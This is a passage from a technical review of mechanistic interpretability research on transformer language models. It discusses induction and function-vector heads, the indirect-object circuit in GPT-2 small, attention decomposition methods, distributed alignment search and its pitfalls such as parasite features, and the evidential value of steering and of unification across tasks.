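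*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The team analysed 34 transformers during training and compared their loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same short period. The models also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice, a case where an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

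Both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key, which makes a single layer enough for induction. One-layer models, which otherwise develop almost no in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, and they describe the evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

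### Heads that encode a task

More commonly, in-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable model will predict "slow". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced this ability to heads whose outputs encode the task, which here is giving the opposite of a word. The sum of these outputs, called a function vector, can make a model perform the task without any examples. In GPT-J, some of the heads with the largest effects looked like induction heads on such prompts but did not behave like them on repeated random tokens.

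Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function-vector head, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased. They selected the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. However, function-vector heads tended to have higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads.

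This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers, who found that removing induction heads made models worse at learning from examples. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with over a billion weights fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two studies measured different abilities, so they disagree less than they seem to.

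The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on learning from examples but selected induction heads only for which tokens they attend to. Yin and Steinhardt partly corrected for this by testing on tasks they had not used to select heads.

They also found that what a head does can change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but no induction head had started as a function-vector head. Induction may therefore be a step towards the more abstract mechanism, which would also explain why accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve when induction heads appeared. Alternatively, these heads may have kept doing induction while also developing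 other functions, which lowered their induction scores.

### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained a whole behaviour in terms of attention heads. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high.

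Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find the heads responsible. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen later component. They started from the model's output and worked backwards. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes.

| Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|
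| Previous-token | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal where the first "John" is |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Read these signals and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
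| Negative name mover | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The model thus finds the answer by elimination. It detects that "John" has occurred twice, passes this information to the last token, and copies the name that remains. The S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John, change the queries of the name movers, which then give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers protect the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

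The researchers used the circuit to make a prediction, which proved correct. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead.

With every head outside the circuit set to its average output, the model kept 87% of the difference between the two names' scores. This result gives limited support for the circuit, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found some where the results differed by up to 3.09,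 nearly as much as the full model's original score difference of 3.56. So the circuit omits something that the model can use. The analysis also takes the feed-forward layers for granted, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are removed.

### Attention patterns as explanations

Wang and colleagues checked their reading of attention patterns with interventions, whereas earlier researchers had often relied on the patterns alone. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that matched particular grammatical relations. In one head, a verb's object attended mostly to the verb. No single head followed the whole syntax tree, so these results suggested a model might divide the tree among several heads. The results did not show that BERT's predictions depended on those heads.

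Barez and colleagues describe a debate over whether attention explains what a model does. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in 2019 that it often does not, because they could find very different attention weights that led to nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong, and that attention weights can't be chosen freely, because training shapes them together with the rest of the model. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so their results don't transfer directly to transformers with hundreds of heads.

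In the equation for a head's output, each attention weight multiplies a vector transformed by W_OV, so a large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. If W_OV shrinks a vector to length 0.1, a weight of 0.9 gives a contribution of length 0.09. If the transformed vector has length 5, a weight of only 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.5. Ferrando and colleagues report that most researchers regard raw attention weights as unreliable explanations, and that newer methods also take the size of the copied vectors into account.

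A second reason is that the vector at a token may hold information from elsewhere in the text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave an attention weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seems to detect places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They also tested 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. At the country's name, the head attended most to the foreign city in 98% of the sentences. However, detecting such mismatches explained only part of what the head did in ordinary text.

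### Several jobs in one head, and one job in several heads

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help the model track the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues examined it on a wide range of texts and found two more jobs. When a number is split into tokens, such as "1" and "776" for "1776", the head attends from the second token to the first. It does the same for the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each job, so the three jobs are probably not cases of one general rule. The researchers add that a more direct test would be to split the head into smaller heads with one job each and show that together they reproduce the original.

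Most heads are harder to describe. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them. They suspect the cause is attention superposition, in which a layer performs more jobs than it has heads by spreading each job over several heads. Suppose one head writes (1, 1) and another writes (1, −1) whenever a certain name appears. Their sum is (2, 0), which lies entirely along the first axis. A researcher who studied either head alone would also see activity along the second axis, which has no effect because the other head cancels it. In 2024, Adam Jermyn and colleagues built a small example in which two heads performed five jobs.

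Another problem is that removing a head can show what the model does without it rather than what the head normally contributes, because backup heads can take over. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. They identified eight of these backup heads, only four of which had closely resembled name movers beforehand. They suspected that the model developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the same circuit in more detail, including its redundant paths and the features that carry information between heads.

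Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of its heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they had to intervene on less than half as many, probably because the other heads had been compensating.

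### Thousands of smaller heads

If the model's own heads mix several jobs, researchers can try to replace them with simpler ones. The method that He and colleagues propose, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, trains a new attention layer to reproduce the output of the original. Each new head writes along one fixed direction w_O, with strength

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (w_V · xⱼ)

where w_V is the direction it reads. For each token, the method keeps only the heads with the largest strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 new heads replace the 32 in each layer, and 128 of them are active at a time. Lorsa resembles a sparse autoencoder, but also shows which earlier tokens each strength came from.

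Some of the new heads were more specific versions of known ones. In Pythia 160M, one performed induction only for the word "you", a computation that two of the original heads had split almost equally. About a quarter of the new heads corresponded to several original heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, some of the new heads took part in arithmetic. For "36+62=", three of them carried information about the first number to the last token. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so even these much smaller units represented the number jointly rather than individually.

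Lorsa's heads did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders in an automated test of how easily a language model could explain their behaviour. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the rest. The test covered only Pythia 160M. Like a sparse autoencoder, Lorsa assumes that each feature is a single direction and does not test this.

Lorsa simplifies what heads copy much more than where they attend. When He and colleagues made the queries and keys smaller, the new layer reproduced the original less well. They therefore kept the original size and had groups of 64 or 128 new heads share the same queries and keys, so these heads are not fully independent. Most of the new heads were never active. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs had the same problem. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests this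 may happen because the combined output of a layer's heads occupies far fewer dimensions than the space allows. Lorsa replaces one layer at a time, so it would miss a function that heads in different layers perform together.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues keep the original heads but divide each attention score into parts. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the activation at the query position as a sum of features fₘ with strengths qₘ, and the one at the key position as a sum of features gₙ with strengths kₙ. Leaving aside constants and reconstruction errors, the score is

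Σₘ Σₙ qₘ kₙ (fₘ W_QK gₙᵀ)

so every pair of features makes its own contribution. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of pair helped to direct attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". With invented numbers, their contributions might look like this:

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature: comes after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
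|---|---|---|
| The word "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

The total is 5. Without the aunt feature at "Sue", the total would be 3, and the weight on "Sue" relative to any other token would fall by a factor of e², or about 7. The head therefore combines the literal rule for induction with a looser one about relatives.

Kamath and colleagues tested the looser rule on "Aunt Sally". They removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only from the attention-score calculation in the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In another test, the model had to give the opposite of "petit", the French word for "small". When they suppressed the features for "opposite" in the queries, the model predicted words meaning "small" instead.

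Luger and colleagues used the same method on a head that helps the model rhyme. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream". The query feature was the vowel sound, and the key feature was a line break after that sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. It differed only in having a more abstract rule for where to attend, which is a good reason to explain where a head attends separately from what it copies.

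In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also study where heads attend, but they search for small subspaces in which queries and keys match. In large language models, they found subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding. Subspaces have an advantage over pairs of single features when a match depends on several dimensions at once. Lorsa's poor results with small queries and keys suggest that this may happen.

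Feature pairs explain a token's score but not its final weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because every alternative scored low, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for such effects by hand. The explanation also depends on the prompt and on which features the autoencoder finds. The feature pairs for the head that joins the parts of a year suggested that it worked for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

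Feature pairs sometimes suggest that a head has fewer jobs than it seems to. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but it is also active when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue, with different features involved each time. The features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head responds to them in much the same way. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, to find content that the model is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and cannot describe the job precisely enough to test the description on the rest.

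## Can causal tests work without assuming a form of encoding?

Harding's test of use ran into the problem that nobody knows how a network's later layers decode an activation. In patching, those layers do the decoding and the researcher only looks at the output, so this problem doesn't seem to arise. The researcher still has to assume a form of encoding to change one variable alone, such as the number of the subject, because that requires deciding which part of the activation holds the variable.

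### Swapping one variable at a time

In causal abstraction, a network carries out an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm, given a fixed translation between the two. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned this definition into distributed alignment search, the method used in the filler-gap experiments described earlier.

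Their main example is a task that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on two inputs, called the base and the source, and gives one variable in the base the value it has in the source. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (A, B, C, D), the algorithm answers "true" for both. Replacing the base's result for the first pair with the source's changes it from "match" to "no match". It then differs from the base's result for the second pair, so the algorithm answers "false". A network that carries out this algorithm should also switch to "false" after the corresponding change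 to its activations.

To see what that change might be, imagine a layer with two neurons. Let L be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, let R be the same for the second pair, and suppose the activation is

h = (0.6L − 0.8R, 0.8L + 0.6R)

Later layers output "true" if L and R have the same sign. Each neuron mixes L and R, but a rotation separates them, since L = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and R = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂.

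| Input | Activation | After rotation (L, R) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, B | (−0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) | true |
| Source: A, B, C, D | (0.2, −1.4) | (−1, −1) | true |
| Base with the source's L | (−1.4, −0.2) | (−1, 1) | false |

To get the last row, the researcher rotates both activations, copies the first coordinate from the source to the base, and rotates the result back. The answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Copying the first neuron instead would give (0.2, 1.4), for which L and R are both positive, so the answer would stay "true". Copying the second neuron also fails. Someone who tried copying only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that this network doesn't use the algorithm.

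In distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent looks for the rotation that makes the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's. The score is called interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network's output equals the algorithm's ÷ all swaps tested

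If "true" and "false" are equally common, guessing gives 50%.

In a trained network with 16 neurons per layer, the method reached 100% in the first layer, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, its score fell to 50%. An alternative algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons in the final step, scored about 50% in every layer.

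Even a perfect score doesn't establish what the variable means. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a part of the activation that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second". But they could split this part further into the identities of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The apparent relation was the two words stored side by side. Trying the same split on the equality network scored 51%, so that network does seem to store sameness itself.

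### Any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the translation to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered alignment maps, the functions that translate activations into the algorithm's variables, and allowed any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm then matches any network, under five assumptions:

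- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as is the case for texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order of layers.
- The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The second almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer that computes with exact numbers. The third can fail in theory, but in practice even models with large vocabularies seem able to produce every output.

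The theorem holds, roughly, because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to the equality task, and its activation is a serial number, 1 for (A, A, B, B) and 2 for (A, B, C, D). A map can translate 1 as "match, match, input 1" and 2 as "no match, no match, input 2". Replacing the first variable of input 1 with that of input 2 gives "no match, match, input 1", a combination that no real input produces. The map can therefore translate it back into any unused activation for which the network answers "false". The swap succeeds even though the network never compared any objects, because the comparison is built into the map.

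Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether the maps that the theorem proves to exist can be found in practice. They replaced the rotation with a small invertible neural network and trained it in the same way. On the equality task, this non-linear map scored almost perfectly in all three layers. With a linear map, the score had dropped sharply in the third layer, so the finding that the variables sit early in the network depended on the choice of map. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80%. But for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, even the non-linear map stayed near 50%, probably because it was still too small.

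Their second task was indirect object identification, for which Wang and colleagues had found a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small. The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record which of the two names is repeated, then predicts the other name. In untrained Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, the non-linear maps reached 100%. These models can't do the task, so they don't even meet the theorem's last assumption. The maps were scored on sentences left out of their training, so an ordinary check for overfitting would not have caught the problem.

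Later in the language model's training, simpler maps could score well. The largest Pythia model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before then. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have the intuition that training gives the variable a linear encoding, which the linear map detects, but say they can't justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, which suggests that these maps, too, can learn part of the task.

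The claim "the network uses this variable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a form of encoding, as in "under some linear map, swaps of this variable change the output as the algorithm predicts". If we replace "linear" with "invertible", the claim becomes true of nearly every network and so provides no information about any of them. So the assumption about encoding not only makes the search easier but is also necessary for the test to be meaningful.

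Philosophers met this problem in 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, ordinary objects carry out practically any computation. A common reply, from David Chalmers, was that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the new theorem is a stronger version of Putnam's argument, since its maps do preserve the effects of interventions. They still accept these matches as a minimal kind of implementation, because anyone who had the map could control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour.

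### Linear maps can also invent a variable

Restricting the map to linear functions excludes lookup tables but not every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the absurd rule that a verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. A competent model would continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so it should contain no variable through which the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

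Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections would not change the model's behavior. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the first coordinate is this neuron and the second is a direction along which positive values make the verb plural and negative values make it singular.

| Sentence | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −2 | −1 | is |
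| The woman next to the counter | 2 | −1 | is |
| "Man" with the diagonal part from "woman" | 0 | 1 | are |

The last row comes from swapping the part of the activation along the diagonal (1, 1). For "man" this part is (−1.5, −1.5), and for "woman" it is (0.5, 0.5), so the swap adds (2, 2). Adding 2 to the gender neuron has no effect, but adding 2 to the number direction makes the verb plural. To a researcher who sees only the swap and the output, gender seems to control the verb.

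Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, even if the model never connects the two directions. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs within each group are similar enough along the separating direction. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

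This also happens in real models without an artificial neuron. In Pythia 1B, a "gender" variable found with a map slightly more flexible than a rotation strongly affected the verb's number. Variables found with plain rotations had weaker and less consistent effects.

The paper's other main example is a more plausible variable. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, swapping in the value "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model solves over 99% of these sums. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find it. The researchers then moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane the map had selected. Activations for sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other.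 For a genuine feature, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the original activations already lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This is good evidence that the model hardly needs the plane, though other components could have compensated for the loss. The researchers also connected the same carry signal to changes other than 10 in the answer, which would be strange if the signal were part of the addition. These results don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model, perhaps with a non-linear encoding.

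In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion, in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that a real feature can also lie partly along directions that have no effect, so finding such a direction doesn't show that an explanation is false. Some of this dispute doesn't apply to parasite features, because both of their directions may be active and useful for other tasks. The difficulty is instead deciding whether the model connects the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues give sufficient conditions for the directions to be independent, such as having unrelated meanings, but no general definition of independence.

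*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a related mistake about truth. In three models that judged whether sums were correct, distributed alignment search found a subspace where interventions could turn wrong judgements into right ones. On new examples, a probe on this subspace predicted the model's own judgement perfectly but predicted the correct judgement only at chance. The subspace encoded the answer the model was about to give, so the researchers' label for it, "arithmetic truth", was wrong.

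### Several algorithms for one network

Even without parasites, a network can match more than one algorithm. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called such explanations non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single one out. Some of these cases are harmless. In the equality network, an algorithm with a variable for only the first pair also scored up to 99%, but it is a less detailed version of the algorithm with variables for both pairs.

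In other cases, the methods really do differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that compares the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but one can recover this from the two values it does store. If the first pair matches, the second pair matches exactly when the answer is "true". If the first pair doesn't match, the second pair matches exactly when the answer is "false". Under a map that includes this step, the circuit is equivalent to the usual algorithm.

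This complicates interventions, because what the researcher must write in one place depends on what is stored in the other. Suppose the circuit has stored "match" and "true", which means the second pair matches. To change only the first comparison in the usual algorithm, the researcher must change both stored values, to "no match" and "false". If the circuit had stored "match" and "false", the same intervention would have required "no match" and "true".

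Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove which changes of coordinates avoid this problem. They assume that each variable has its own block of coordinates. Every causal abstraction built on those blocks then survives any invertible transformation within each block and any reordering of the coordinates. Any other transformation breaks at least one such abstraction. Researchers studying the weekday circle therefore needn't agree on the axes of its plane, as long as they always swap the whole plane. The theorem doesn't help them find the plane, because it takes the correct blocks as given.

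### What could restrict the map?

| Restriction | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only rotations or linear maps | Lookup tables | Misses variables with a non-linear encoding |
| The map must work on new kinds of input | Maps that memorise details such as names | Requires a decision about which inputs belong to the task |
| Only variables and rules from linguistics | Rules that no theory of grammar would propose | Misses solutions unknown to linguists |
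| The score must exceed that of an untrained model | Success due only to the power of the map | Requires a second search, and the baseline can be unfair |

Limiting complexity revives the dispute over how simple a probe should be, which researchers never settled. The sums with a carry show why the limit is hard to set. When rotations fail, the variable may be absent or encoded in another form. A more flexible map could tell these apart, but it may also produce parasites. One improvement would be to report scores for a series of maps, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues did for Pythia. A variable that needs only a linear map in the trained model but an eight-layer map in an untrained one is better supported than one that needs eight layers in both.

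New inputs are a more informative test. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score on indirect object identification fell to a low level. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation the main condition for a good explanation. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

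A failure on new inputs is ambiguous, though, because the model may use a different method for them. Success isn't conclusive either, since the parasite features also worked on test sentences and sums left out of training. This is presumably because a direction for gender or for carrying is consistent across many inputs. Detecting these features would require new inputs that separate the two directions, such as sentences with plural subjects of both genders.

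In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps that fit known rules of language. One example is a rule that changes "n" to "ng" before "g". Switching off a feature for this rule should turn "sengge" back into "senge", and switching it on should produce the incorrect "sengde" from "sende". A word without the relevant sounds should stay the same. These predictions are more specific than a single change of output. The restriction would exclude gender as a cause of plural verbs, but it wouldn't have excluded the carried 1, because people learn that step in arithmetic. It could also make researchers too confident in existing theory, since a model may process language in ways that no linguist has described. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

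Untrained models are a control here, as random labels are for probes. In their original paper, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that distributed alignment search couldn't raise the score above chance on small untrained networks, but the score rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. So even a search limited to rotations can find accidental structure if the layer has enough neurons.

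Comparing a trained model with its untrained version can be unfair to the trained model. Fully trained Pythia models with 31 and 70 million weights scored lower than their untrained versions, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions and were harder for the map to use. A parasite feature would probably beat the untrained baseline, because it uses a steering direction that training created.

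No single restriction is enough, and evidence of necessity is usually missing. Swapping part of an activation shows only that the part is sufficient to change the answer, so researchers should also test whether it is necessary by removing it, as in the test on sums with a carry.

### Steering without the concept

Steering is an even weaker test than a swap, because the researcher adds a vector without checking how the model's activations on ordinary inputs vary along it. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tests whether vectors that steer a model towards a concept also match the model's representation of that concept. It covers 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and uses sparse autoencoders to break each vector down into elements. If a vector encodes its concept, the element for that concept should be among the strongest in the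 vector.

The right element appeared in the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors calculated directly from activations seemed to match some elements, but those elements mostly represented formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, but they were nearly at right angles to the elements for their concepts. Shukla therefore proposes structural specificity testing, which requires a steering vector both to change behaviour and to match concept-specific features more closely than a calibrated random baseline does.

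The result is strong evidence against inferring a representation from successful steering. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks a linear representation of these concepts, because the test also assumes that the autoencoder found the right elements and that their labels are correct. A concept spread over many elements would also fail the test. Like distributed alignment search, structural specificity testing depends on a structural hypothesis, here that each concept has its own element.

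Other work finds the same gap by different methods. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examines function vectors, the sums of head outputs that make a model perform a task. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy, but converting them into words with the model's output matrix gave incoherent lists. Of ten vectors that steered the model but were hard to decode, a non-linear probe decoded five, and no decoder in the study worked on the others. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that a concept's function vector from open-ended questions is nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. Such a vector may encode how to answer in a given format more than it encodes the concept.

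The way researchers measure steering can also create an apparent effect. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention may seem to repair a model's reasoning when it only makes some answer labels more common. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), steering at first seemed more specific to the intended concept in larger models. This trend depended on combining particular units of steering strength with a fixed layer and a measurement of only the answer's first token. With a different measure of specificity and 24 concepts, no version of the analysis showed a significant trend.

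A successful steering vector provides only one of the two directions that make up a parasite feature. To argue that this direction represents a concept, researchers also have to show that ordinary inputs involving the concept move the activation along it, and that removing the direction makes the model do worse on those inputs.

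## Does finding the same structure in many tasks strengthen an explanation?

Most of the tests described so far examine one hypothesis on one task, where a flexible method can produce a match whether or not the hypothesis is true. Researchers can also look for the same structure in other tasks. If networks seem to encode subjects and objects in a certain form, and the same form then appears in lists, arithmetic and computer code, each result seems to make the others more credible. Zhang and McCoy (2026) defend this reasoning in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They argue that when an experiment based on a structural hypothesis succeeds, its success is also evidence for the hypothesis, which researchers usually treat as a technical detail that makes the experiment possible.

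The argument has two parts. First, a structure found in one task could fail in another. If a researcher learns a direction for "plural" from sentences about keys, then uses it unchanged on sentences about people, it could fail there because training fitted it only to the sentences about keys. Second, one structure that covers ten behaviours needs fewer assumptions than ten unrelated explanations, each supported only by its own evidence, and a failure on any of the ten would count against it.

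Results on one kind of input don't always carry over to another. Interventions learned on questions also worked on relative clauses, but truth probes trained on short lists did much worse on longer lists.

### Why unification counts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The argument from risk relies on one of these virtues, fruitfulness. An explanation's fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data nobody had when they devised it, much like a model's score on a held-out test set.

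For economy, the relevant virtue is unification, which is how well an explanation connects observations that would otherwise look separate. When the data are already in hand, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it co-explanation and define it as

log [ P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

where E is the explanation and the x's are the observations. Suppose E says that one mechanism serves two tasks, but leaves it open whether a certain intervention will disable that mechanism. Each task then has a 50% chance of failing, but they fail together or not at all, so the probability that both fail is 0.5. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25. The ratio is 2, so if both tasks do fail, the co-explanation is 1 bit. With a separate, independent mechanism for each task, it would be 0.

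An explanation can also unify too cheaply. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that scientists explain by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. He required the patterns to be strict, because "God wanted it so" would otherwise unify everything. The flexible maps that match any algorithm to any network have the same defect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address it with another virtue, being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve

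log accuracy − complexity

so that nobody can adjust it to fit each new result without paying a price.

Some researchers rate circuit explanations poorly on unification, because circuits are mostly studied one at a time and no general law predicts which ones a network will contain. Induction heads are a partial exception, since models use them for many tasks.

### Twenty-five shared heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one task also explains another. They started from the indirect object identification circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. Their second task, Colored Objects, lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium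 and first confirmed that it also has the indirect object identification circuit.

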